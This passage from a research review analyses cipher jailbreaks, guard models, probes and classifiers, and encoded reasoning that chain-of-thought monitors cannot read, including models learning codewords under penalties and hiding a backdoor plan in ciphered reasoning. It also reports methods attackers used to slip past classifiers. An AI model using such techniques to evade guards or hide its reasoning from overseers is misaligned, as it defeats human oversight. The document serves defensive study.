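Studies of model size are less encouraging than studies of capability. Howe and colleagues found that size alone doesn't reliably protect a model. They also compared the computing power needed to attack a model with that needed to defend it through adversarial training, which means training the model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn from but more computing power in total. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could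 eventually take more computing power than defending it.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. It also reported that safety got worse after preference training and after reinforcement learning. This result and the improvement Zhang and colleagues saw in Tülu 3 can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Over the same stages, Tülu 3's refusals of harmful plain-text requests fell slightly, from 100% to 96%, while its refusals of harmless ones fell from 45% to 16%. A test with only harmful requests would show the small loss of safety but not the better judgment.

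Older research doesn't settle the question either. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of safety benchmarks by Ren and others as finding that jailbreaks succeed less often on capable models, but an OpenAI paper on reasoning cites the same analysis as finding that robustness to jailbreaks falls as pretraining grows.

### Reasoning as a defense

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether a model resists attacks better when it reasons for longer. The researchers varied the reasoning effort of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. Because each model's parameters stay the same, this method avoids many of the problems of comparing different models.

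In one set of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker had filled with examples of wrong answers. Longer reasoning pushed the attack's success rate toward zero, but when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the rate rose before it fell. The model had to solve the problem before it could give that answer, and with very little reasoning it couldn't follow the pattern.

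This rise and fall matches the earlier table of weak, middling and strong models, but here it happens within a single model. A little reasoning lets the model do what the attacker wants, and more reasoning lets it detect that it shouldn't. The example is also harmless and anyone can check the answer, so a vague judge or a disputed safety policy can't explain the result.

The results on real safety policies were more mixed. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. The researchers then tested each level with attacks that had succeeded at the other levels. These worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

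When an automated attacker could rewrite StrongREJECT's requests freely, longer reasoning made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the sign of harmful intent, leaving a question that OpenAI's policy might allow the model to answer. The judge still compared the reply with the original harmful request and counted it as a successful attack. Reasoning can help a model apply a policy, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the policy itself.

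To handle a disguised request correctly, a model must recover its meaning, know the relevant rule, and apply that rule to the recovered meaning. Zaremba and colleagues say their results concern only the ability to apply a rule to unfamiliar cases. Their work is therefore evidence about R, although longer reasoning also tends to raise U.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, more robust, but only if the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. If the attacker could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model may work through harmful details before deciding to refuse, and a longer chain of thought gives it more room to do so. Users of open models can normally read the whole chain, so longer reasoning protects these models least.

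*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, because these models are better at applying a safety rule to an unfamiliar input. If so, reasoning increases the benefit of good safety training but can't replace it.

The most direct evidence on ciphers comes from *MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight ordinary models and four reasoning models on 520 harmful requests. Each model received each request in 21 disguises. For every ordinary model, at least one disguise worked on more than 93% of the requests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant reasoning model, the figure was 45%. Unlike the other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 was no more resistant than the ordinary models.

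In a smaller test, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed mostly because the models refused, while attacks on the weaker Falcon3 10B failed for more varied reasons. This is what we would expect if U was high in the two commercial models and whether an attack failed depended mostly on R. But R was not high enough to stop a persistent attacker. With up to ten tries per request, the attack succeeded on 60 of 100 requests to Gemini, 68 to Claude and 88 to Falcon3.

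### The shrinking jailbreak tax

Weak models used to provide some accidental safety because they failed to answer disguised requests. Anthropic's study of the jailbreak tax, published in May 2026, shows how quickly that protection is disappearing. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, using harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

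They measured the loss relative to each model's normal accuracy:

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Averaged over jailbreaks and benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points). Some of the difference is due to reasoning effort rather than the model, because only Opus 4.6 was run at maximum effort.

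For ciphers, the tax fell gradually from weaker to stronger models, and decoding seems to explain much of this. The researchers read transcripts from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that decoding success correlated with the precision of the answers at r = 0.793. Differences in decoding therefore account statistically for about 63% of the variation in precision. The correlation comes from one benchmark and one family of models, and it doesn't prove that decoding caused the difference.

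The losses on different benchmarks support the same conclusion. Haiku 4.5 lost between 26% and 35% on every benchmark, whether or not the questions needed much reasoning, as we would expect if it often failed to understand the question. The stronger models lost little on questions that mostly required recall and more on those that required reasoning. They could evidently understand the disguised questions but reasoned about them less well. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the jailbreak and the task compete for the same capacity, which resembles the overload explanation.

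Multiple-choice scores also hide some failures to understand. A model that can't read a question with four options can still guess correctly a quarter of the time. If g is the score from guessing and a model answers at its normal accuracy whenever it understands, then:

U = (accuracy under the jailbreak − g) / (normal accuracy − g)

If a hypothetical model's accuracy falls from 65% to 43.5%, its relative loss is 33%, but with g at 25%, its U is only 46%. A model with a moderate tax can therefore still fail to understand much of what it reads, and when a model's tax falls to zero, its reading may have improved more than its scores did.

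None of this shows that refusal fails, because the questions were harmless and the study measured U and the quality of the answers but not R. A model could read all 19 ciphers perfectly and refuse every harmful request in them. Most of the jailbreaks also failed to get past the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its models. But the results do rule out relying on bad answers as a safety margin, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers of frontier models against it.

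Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long or complicated tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 built to be helpful without the usual refusals performed 40% worse on average on an agentic task under several of the jailbreaks. Real misuse may be more like that task than a multiple-choice exam.

### What developers report about recent models

The companies' own tests show R rising in many cases, but not with every new model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the improvement to new robustness training techniques, so general capability may have contributed little. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra also resisted jailbreaks better over longer interactions.

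An earlier release shows the effect of reasoning. On a version of StrongREJECT without the easiest cases, OpenAI found that the thinking version of GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor, while the instant version did worse than its own. Some of the instant model's apparent failures were grader errors, but only the thinking version showed a clear improvement in safety.

Anthropic's recent results are also mixed. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Over longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. By contrast, Anthropic reported that on some cybersecurity tests Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic rated its more capable Opus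 and Mythos models above Sonnet 5 on overall alignment.

Results for the public version of a model can be misleading. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable is the same model as Mythos with classifiers added. An attack on Fable can fail because the model refused or because a classifier intervened, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. The red-team study that found Fable 5.1 easier to break than Fable 5 therefore doesn't show by itself that the underlying model's R fell.

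OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The same applies to jailbreak tests. A high refusal rate on known attacks shows that the model can refuse those attacks, but mismatched generalization concerns attacks that nobody thought to include in the tests.

### What this implies for U and R

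U is rising and will probably keep rising, because developers want models that read more languages and formats and reason better about what they read. Until U reaches its ceiling for a given form of input, attacks in that form will work more often unless R rises too.

OpenAI's reported improvement for Astra gives a sense of how much R has to rise to compensate. If the models understood every request in that test, the share they failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of 4.8. That would just cancel out a rise in U from 21% to 100%. If the previous model could read a cipher half the time and the new model could always read it, the new model would be less than half as vulnerable. If the previous model could read it only 5% of the time, the new model would be about four times as vulnerable, even with its better refusals.

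This calculation also assumes that R rises as much for a cipher as it does for the attacks in OpenAI's test. That is more plausible for a model that reasons. The results for Tülu 3 suggest that a model that doesn't reason can read a new form of text perfectly and still refuse requests written in it less than half as often as requests in plain English.

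## Guard models weaker than the model they protect

When a guard model screens every request and reply, a disguised request has to get past both the main model's refusal training and the guard. If G is the share of harmful exchanges that the guard stops, and its mistakes are unrelated to the main model's, the earlier formula gains a third factor:

success = U × (1 − R) × (1 − G)

A guard that stops 95% of harmful exchanges would make an attack succeed one twentieth as often. But G depends on what the guard can read. Let U_g be the share of texts in a given form that the guard understands, F the share of harmful texts it flags when it understands them, and B the share of texts it flags when it doesn't. Then:

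G = U_g × F + (1 − U_g) × B

The last term also appears in the guard's false-alarm rate for harmless texts in the same form, because a guard that can't read a text has little basis for judging whether it is harmful.

### The parity argument

Wei and colleagues called their standard, that safeguards should match the model they protect, "safety-capability parity". The argument for it needs three premises:

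1. The main model can read some inputs that the guard cannot.
2. A guard cannot judge what it cannot read.
3. A guard cannot afford to block everything it cannot read.

If all three premises hold, B must be low, so G is low for inputs that only the main model understands. Wei and colleagues did not state the third premise, but without it a guard could block every message it didn't understand. They expected the gap between models and weaker guards to grow as models gain new skills, which developers can't easily predict. They said parity between guard and model may be necessary, but did not claim it would be enough.

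*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The model flagged 81.6% of 1,879 harmful requests in plain text, but only 32.7% of the same requests in Zulu, 4.8% in a Caesar cipher and 2.6% in Base64.

These low rates could mean that the guard couldn't read the requests, or that it read them and missed the harm. To find out, Yang and colleagues added a layer of ordinary software that recognizes the three disguises and turns the text back into English before the guard sees it. They report the effect only as an average over ten attacks, seven of which this layer should leave unchanged. If the results for those seven stayed the same, decoding raised detection of the disguised requests from about 13% to about 75%, close to the rate for plain text. The guard could therefore recognize most of the harmful requests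 once it could read them.

Fine-tuning the guard on 940 jailbreak examples worked about as well. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuned guard flagged about 81% of the disguised requests without any decoding. But it may not have learned to read them. Every training example was harmful, so the guard could have learned to treat anything in Base64 as unsafe, which would raise B and leave U_g unchanged.

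The false-alarm test can't rule this out, because its 2,000 harmless requests were ordinary instructions with no disguise. The paper combines false alarms with detection in one score:

overall score = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for Llama Guard alone and 1.1% for the full system. Neither figure measures how often the guard would block a harmless message in Base64.

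Guards now cover more languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that PolyGuard's developers report coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's developers report 119. But much of the training data is machine-translated English safety data, so a guard may officially cover a language and still miss how people make threats in it.

### Three guards against one attack

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested the parity argument directly with bijection learning, their attack that teaches a model an invented code in the prompt. One guard screened the inputs to the protected model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another screened its outputs. Both guards could see the whole conversation, including the examples that taught the code.

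Three models served as guards, with instructions to look for unsafe content but no special training. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, with up to six tries at each. The 100 harmless requests were in the same code, with one try at each.

| Guard | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | not applicable |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near zero | 96% |
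| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues expected the two weaker guards to fail, and both did. GPT-4o-mini let most of the attacks through. It lowered the success rate by nine points, which is only slightly better than chance, since blocking 12% of exchanges at random would have lowered it by about five. Haiku stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked nearly all the harmless requests.

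Neither guard could reliably distinguish harmful from harmless messages in this code, which supports the second premise. But a guard must still allow or block a message it cannot decode, and the two models had very different defaults. In the formula, B was about 0.12 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.96 for Haiku. A weak guard can therefore stop attacks it cannot decode, if the developer is willing to block almost every message in that form.

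More surprisingly, the Sonnet guard lowered the success rate by only 10 points, even though it was as capable as the model it protected and could presumably read the code just as well. It blocked none of the harmless requests, so it wasn't guessing. Its U_g was probably high and its F low.

The 10 points may understate how much the guard caught, because the attacker needed only one success in six tries. The guard caught about 22% of the harmful answers if every try at every request was equally likely to succeed, and about 72% if the same requests succeeded on every try. The true figure is probably in between, but even at 72%, an attacker who kept trying would usually get through.

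A guard as capable as the main model may have failed because it shared that model's weakness. As a chatbot, Sonnet could read the code but didn't reliably recognize harm in it, and calling it a guard wouldn't change that. A guard that first wrote out the conversation in plain English might have done better, but the experiment didn't include one. Using Sonnet as the guard was also expensive, since every exchange took three calls to Sonnet instead of one.

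### A proof about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no better design would fix guards like the ones in this experiment. It considers a developer who does not trust a model and puts a filter in front of it. While training the filter, the developer can send the model prompts and see its answers. But the filter has no access to the model's internals, and it has to run faster than the model.

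The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several and generally believe they are secure, but no one has proved it.

Under that assumption, the theorem for input filters runs as follows. Take any source of varied, harmless prompts. There is then a model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. In symbols:

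P(filter flags a harmful prompt) − P(filter flags a harmless prompt) ≈ 0

A filter that lets nearly all the harmless prompts through must then let nearly all the harmful ones through too. This is close to a mathematical version of the parity argument, with computing time instead of capability.

The theorem for output filters is stronger in one way, because it holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model. For every model, there is a second model that is about as fast and whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's. However, the theorem concerns harm that is hard to see in the text, such as the damaging consequences of a business plan. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize.

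Both theorems prove that such models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial to cryptographers later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a filter will fail on a model that nobody designed to defeat it.

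The input theorem also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in such a filter, because a developer who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Neither theorem covers a guard with access to the model's internals, which several recent defenses have.

### Detecting a disguise without reading it

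A guard can detect that a message is encoded without understanding it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects encoded text from the way models split it into tokens. A tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, has single tokens for common words but builds unfamiliar strings from short pieces. One English passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token, but 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, when written in a Caesar cipher.

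Their filter flags any text whose average falls below a threshold. They tested it on about 20,000 English prompts and the same prompts in five encodings, including Base64 and binary. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.9%, depending on the encoding and the tokenizer. The filter adds almost no computation, because the model has to tokenize the text anyway. It works on pieces as short as about three tokens, so a developer can slide it along a message to find a coded passage inside ordinary text.

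The paper gives no false-alarm rate for real traffic, but its results suggest one for the test prompts. With each tokenizer, accuracy was identical for four of the five encodings. The same plain prompts appear in every comparison, so most of the errors were probably plain prompts that the filter flagged by mistake. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, that would mean a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, which is high for a filter that blocks messages outright.

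The method also has trouble with some languages. Chinese and Arabic text has few characters per token even when it isn't encoded, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer to recognize those scripts. They did not test rare languages in the Latin alphabet, such as Zulu or Hmong. These would probably split into short tokens too, and the filter might treat their speakers as attackers. The filter also can't catch attacks that rely on role-play or metaphor, because they use ordinary words.

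The filter still weakens the second premise of the parity argument. It can't judge whether a coded message is harmful, but it can identify the messages that need a more capable reader. If it passes those on instead of blocking them, a false alarm costs some computing time and the user never notices. The cost per exchange is then:

cost = cost of the first check + (share passed on) × (cost of the second check)

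If the first check forwards one message in twenty, the developer can choose a second guard that uses twenty times as much compute per message as a small guard, and its total compute will be the same as running the small guard on every message.

### Reading the reply along with the request

Another option is to screen the model's replies. Even if an attacker disguises the request, the reply has to contain something useful, and a weak guard can read it if it is in plain English. Attackers respond by asking the model to disguise its reply as well.

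*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an earlier version of the guards that Anthropic uses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. That version had one classifier for requests and a separate one that saw only replies. Testers got past it in two ways. They scattered the pieces of a request through a longer harmless text, or they had the model write its reply in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the request.

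Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", a single guard that reads the reply as the model writes it, with the request in view. A substitution that looks innocent in the reply is easier to notice next to the instruction that set it up. Requests split into scattered pieces are also easier to detect, because the model often reassembles them as it answers. The researchers did this without new training, by letting the classifier they had trained on requests read the replies too.

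Human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. A weakness counted as serious if one method of attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but with so few weaknesses, a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in four. Attackers also needed longer to find an attack that drew answers to all eight questions. They found four such attacks on the old system, which took an average of 27 hours each, and only one on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

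The exchange classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, protected the much more capable Claude Opus 4. So giving a weaker guard more of the conversation made it more effective without making it more capable.

### Using the protected model's own reading

The protected model has already read the message, so a guard could use its understanding. The simplest way would be to have the model rewrite each disguised request in plain English for the guard. Yang and colleagues' results suggest this would help, because Llama Guard detected far more of these requests once it had them in plain text. Their decoding software handles only the three disguises they built it for, whereas a capable model could decode many more, including codes invented for a single conversation.

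Researchers do not seem to have tested this arrangement directly. Its obvious weakness is that the guard would depend on a faithful translation from the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Even without manipulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have changed or dropped words when Maskey and colleagues asked it to decode harmful text. A separate copy of the model that only translated would be harder to manipulate, but it would require another call.

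A cheaper method is to read the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ is again an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed by a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

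*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's account of probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, makes the same argument about cost. Using an equally capable model to monitor every exchange could double the developer's bill. But Google also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which matters because users often paste in whole documents or codebases.

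How well a probe handles disguised text should depend on whether the model represents it in the same way as plain text. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured this for Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the activations for English sentences with those for the same sentences in 53 natural languages, counting English itself, and 20 ciphers. At each layer of the model they computed:

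score = average similarity of matching sentences − average similarity of non-matching sentences

A high score means that the model represents a sentence by its meaning, whatever language the sentence is in. The score for natural languages peaked at layer 57, in the later part of the model, while the score for ciphers was much lower throughout.

Verma and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the activations at layer 57, using about half of the languages and ciphers. It was 86% accurate on natural languages and 73% on ciphers, and about 120 times faster than the next fastest guard. On MultiJail it scored 93.8%, compared with 66.9% for Llama Guard 3, but MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

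The weaker result on ciphers may be less worrying than it looks. If the model doesn't represent the meaning of a coded request, the probe will miss the harm, but the model probably can't give a useful answer either. The dangerous cases are those where the model understands the request and the probe still misses the harm. An average over 20 ciphers, some of which Llama probably couldn't read, doesn't show how common such cases are. To find out, testers would need to report the probe's accuracy separately for messages the model could decode.

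Probes also make different mistakes from ordinary guards. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard at similar false-alarm rates, 3.7% and 3.0%. The probe detected 30.6 percentage points more of the jailbreaks than Llama Guard did, but only 64.7% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for Llama Guard.

The same paper tested two detectors that read only the text. Their results show that a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. One detected 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs, much like the Haiku guard. The other flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs and missed every plainly harmful request.

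### Classifiers in use

Anthropic's newer system combines several of these ideas. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 watches every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a similar probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe was using information that the text alone doesn't provide. (The researchers chose the weights on the same data they tested on, which flatters the result a little, though equal weights did nearly as well.)

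Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. Costs are relative to the oldest:

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
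| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The probe makes this possible because the exchanges it flags get a second look instead of being refused, so it can flag liberally. On Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged only 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the probe had blocked every exchange it passed on, it would have refused about 110 times as many as the full system flagged.

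The robustness results are based on very few discovered weaknesses. If the oldest and newest systems were equally strong, the newest would still look this much better by chance about one time in seven. The researchers also changed the test questions and the rewards for attackers partway through. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the test program found an attack that could get detailed answers to all eight questions from the newest system. But experts outside the program found such attacks on the previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

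Anthropic's deployed classifiers blocked most of the cipher jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested. The few complex ones that often got through made the model much less accurate.

This is a good record for a guard weaker than the model it protects, and it counts against a strict version of the parity argument. That argument leaves out some of the guard's advantages: it is trained specifically on a narrow set of dangers, it sees both sides of the conversation, and the probe lets it use some of Sonnet 4.5's understanding. Huang and colleagues' guards had only general instructions and had to cover every kind of harm in HarmBench.

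Anthropic's classifiers also don't need to read every cipher, because they are trained to block some ciphers without decoding them. The Haiku guard uses the same strategy, which according to the third premise should block too many harmless messages. Whether it does depends on how many harmless messages look like the ones it is meant to block. If one message in 10,000 were harmless text in a cipher, and the guard blocked 96% of those, the overall refusal rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. Almost nobody would notice except the few people with a good reason to write in cipher.

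The same policy would be much harder to defend for a rare language. Few people need to talk to a chatbot in an invented code, but blocking Zulu would shut out everyone who wants to use the model in that language. The third premise holds for languages, and the guard has to be able to read them.

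## Reasoning that a monitor cannot read

In a cipher jailbreak, an attacker writes a request in code and the model has to understand it. An agent could also write its own chain of thought in a form that a monitor cannot read. If that text still helps the model reach its answer, it is encoded reasoning. Encoded reasoning demands more of the model than a cipher jailbreak does, because the model has to write each step in code and then work from that step to the next.

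A model can learn to reason in ways a monitor cannot read without anyone intending it. If developers penalize a model during training for writing certain things in its chain of thought, it could learn to express the same thoughts in other words. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which banning particular phrases had roughly this effect. The models learned substitutes that were harder to interpret and kept using them outside the training examples.

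### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Steganography means hiding information inside text that looks ordinary. The classical way to detect it is to compare a suspicious text with innocent ones and look for statistical differences. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for a model's reasoning, because nobody can collect innocent samples without already knowing which reasoning hides something. Strange wording is also an unreliable sign of hidden information. OpenAI's o3 model has produced reasoning with odd word choices that could be a code or a harmless by-product of training, and a well-made code might look normal.

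Their alternative is to ignore how a text looks and measure what different readers can do with it. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original in the mathematical sense, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. The usable information in a text is the improvement it brings to a particular reader's success at a particular task:

usable information = success with the text − success without it

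"Success" here means the best average score the reader can reach, given its own limits. The score can be accuracy or anything else the tester cares about.

The tester then compares two readers. One can decode the text, if there is anything to decode; for encoded reasoning, this is the model that wrote it. The other is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between what the text is worth to each of them:

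gap = usable information for the decoder − usable information for the other reader

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of puzzles without any reasoning and 90% after reading its own chain of thought, a gain of 50 points. A comparable model also solves 40% unaided, but only 50% with the same text, a gain of 10. The gap is 40 points. Because that figure depends on the kind of score, Anwar and colleagues also divide it by the decoder's gain:

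normalized gap = 1 − (other reader's gain / decoder's gain)

In the example, this is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8, so the second model misses four fifths of the first model's gain from the text. A value of 0 means that both models gain equally, and 1 means that the second model gains nothing.

A gap indicates a code only if the other reader has comparable ability. A much weaker model might solve 10% of the puzzles unaided and 30% with the text. Its gain would be 20 points and the normalized gap would be 0.6, even if the reasoning were in plain English and the weak model just couldn't follow it. Anwar and colleagues prove that such false positives can occur, and regard them as a sign that the reader is unsuitable as a monitor. That is fair, but someone using a weak monitor can't tell from the gap alone whether the reasoning is in a hidden code or is too difficult for the monitor to follow.

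A weak reader can also produce a negative gap. If the same model went from 10% to 70%, it would gain 60 points, more than the writer did, because it had more room to improve.

The method works only if the tester can show the same text to both readers, score their decisions without letting them do any damage, and see the effects within the test. A chain of thought usually meets these conditions. But if the hidden content matters only later, as with a plan to act under some future circumstance, neither reader's score will change, so the gap will be zero.

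### What Anwar and colleagues measured

Current models can barely hide their reasoning, so the experiments had to simulate hidden reasoning. In the simplest experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on math, science and coin-tracking problems. This copy of the model saw the original text, while a second copy saw a version with a share of the words encoded in ROT13. As the researchers raised that share from none to all of the words, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

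This worked only after they had spelled out the numbers as words, because ROT13 changes letters and leaves digits alone. When the digits remained, the gap on the two math-heavy datasets never exceeded 0.15, even with every word encoded. Text that looks like gibberish to a person was still quite useful to a model for finding the answer.

The same encoded text could be opaque for another purpose. The researchers took some of the reasoning and added sentences in which the model remarked that it was being evaluated. They then asked the second reader to spot these sentences. The gap rose sharply with encoding on this task. The gap for a given text therefore depends on the task, and a monitor that can follow a model's arithmetic might still miss what the model has written about its situation.

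In the second experiment, a small Qwen2.5 model had to track a coin through a series of flips. Training rewarded it for correct answers and penalized it for writing "heads" or "tails", so it learned to use codewords. One version used two codewords and another used four. A reader trained on the same task then tried to name the final state of the coin from the text:

| Codewords used by the writer | Codewords the reader knew | Normalized gap |
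|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.01 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | None | 0.92 |

The two middle rows both involve two unfamiliar codewords, but their gaps are very different. A reader already familiar with half the code can probably follow much of the text and may infer the rest from context. Counting unfamiliar codewords is therefore a poor substitute for testing the reader.

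These gaps probably overstate what a careful monitor would miss, because the readers had to answer without reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues made readers reason for longer about the two-codeword text, the gap shrank. The readers also stated the codewords' meaning more often, so they were decoding the text, not just guessing better. This happened with both a 3-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter reader. But this code has only two words, for the two states of a coin, and it's unclear how much extra reasoning would help with a more complex one.

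Paraphrasing also helped, depending on how the paraphraser was trained. The researchers nearly eliminated the gap by rewarding a small model for rewriting the text so that the second reader could use it and the writer would still reach the same answer. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers did not have this effect, presumably because its training didn't reward replacing the codewords with clear words.

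The third experiment, which was closer to a realistic threat, used GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning written in a cipher. The model had to solve a programming problem while planting a flaw that only a secret input would trigger, and other models had to find that input by reading its ciphered reasoning. The gap widened as the number of training examples grew.

GPT-4.1 readers did better relative to the writer than GPT-5 readers did, even though GPT-5 is more capable. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family share tendencies that help them decode each other's text. If so, a monitor's model family can matter more than its capability.

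They also suggest that GPT-5 has stricter guardrails and may have declined to extract the secret. That would again confuse U with R, since a reader that refuses to decode a text gets the same score as one that can't. The case for kinship is only suggestive until someone tests GPT-5 on a harmless secret in the same cipher, which would help separate the two explanations.

A zero gap doesn't show that the writer is behaving well, either. In the last experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided them from its own summaries. The data was biased by nationality, and training penalized any explicit mention of it, so the model learned to write in a negative tone about one group and a positive tone about the other. An untrained copy predicted the decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained model did, at 88%. The summaries improved the untrained copy's accuracy about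 twice as much as the trained model's, because the untrained copy was less accurate without them.

The tone was therefore a code that any capable model could read, so by this definition it wasn't steganography. Yet neither model could work out the applicants' nationality from the summaries. A monitor could have predicted the rejections fairly well and still missed the reason for them.

### Reading a cipher and thinking in it

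A chain of thought in cipher is dangerous only if the model can reason well in it. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) tested whether models can do this, using 28 ciphers and up to 10 models. They prompted and fine-tuned each model to reason in each cipher, and measured its reasoning by its accuracy on math problems. They also checked whether the models could translate ciphered text into English.

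The models often translated accurately but did much worse on the math when they had to reason in the same cipher. Even frontier models struggled with the less familiar ciphers, though they could reason accurately in well-known ones such as ROT13. (Open-weight models had failed at this with prompting alone, so the ability seems to depend on the model's strength or on fine-tuning.)

Thinking in a code should be harder than reading it. A model reading a cipher can tolerate mistakes, because the rest of the sentence usually makes a garbled word clear. Jailbreaks in invented ciphers, for example, sometimes succeeded after only partial decoding. The model can also switch to English after translating. A model that reasons in cipher has to keep producing coded text, and each step depends on the ones before it. If it garbles 1% of its words at random, a 200-word chain of thought has a 13% chance of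 containing no errors. Not every error would ruin the answer, but some would cause mistakes in later steps.

A drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the ciphered reasoning is useless. A model can solve some problems without writing any reasoning, so the relevant comparison is how much of the benefit of reasoning survives the cipher:

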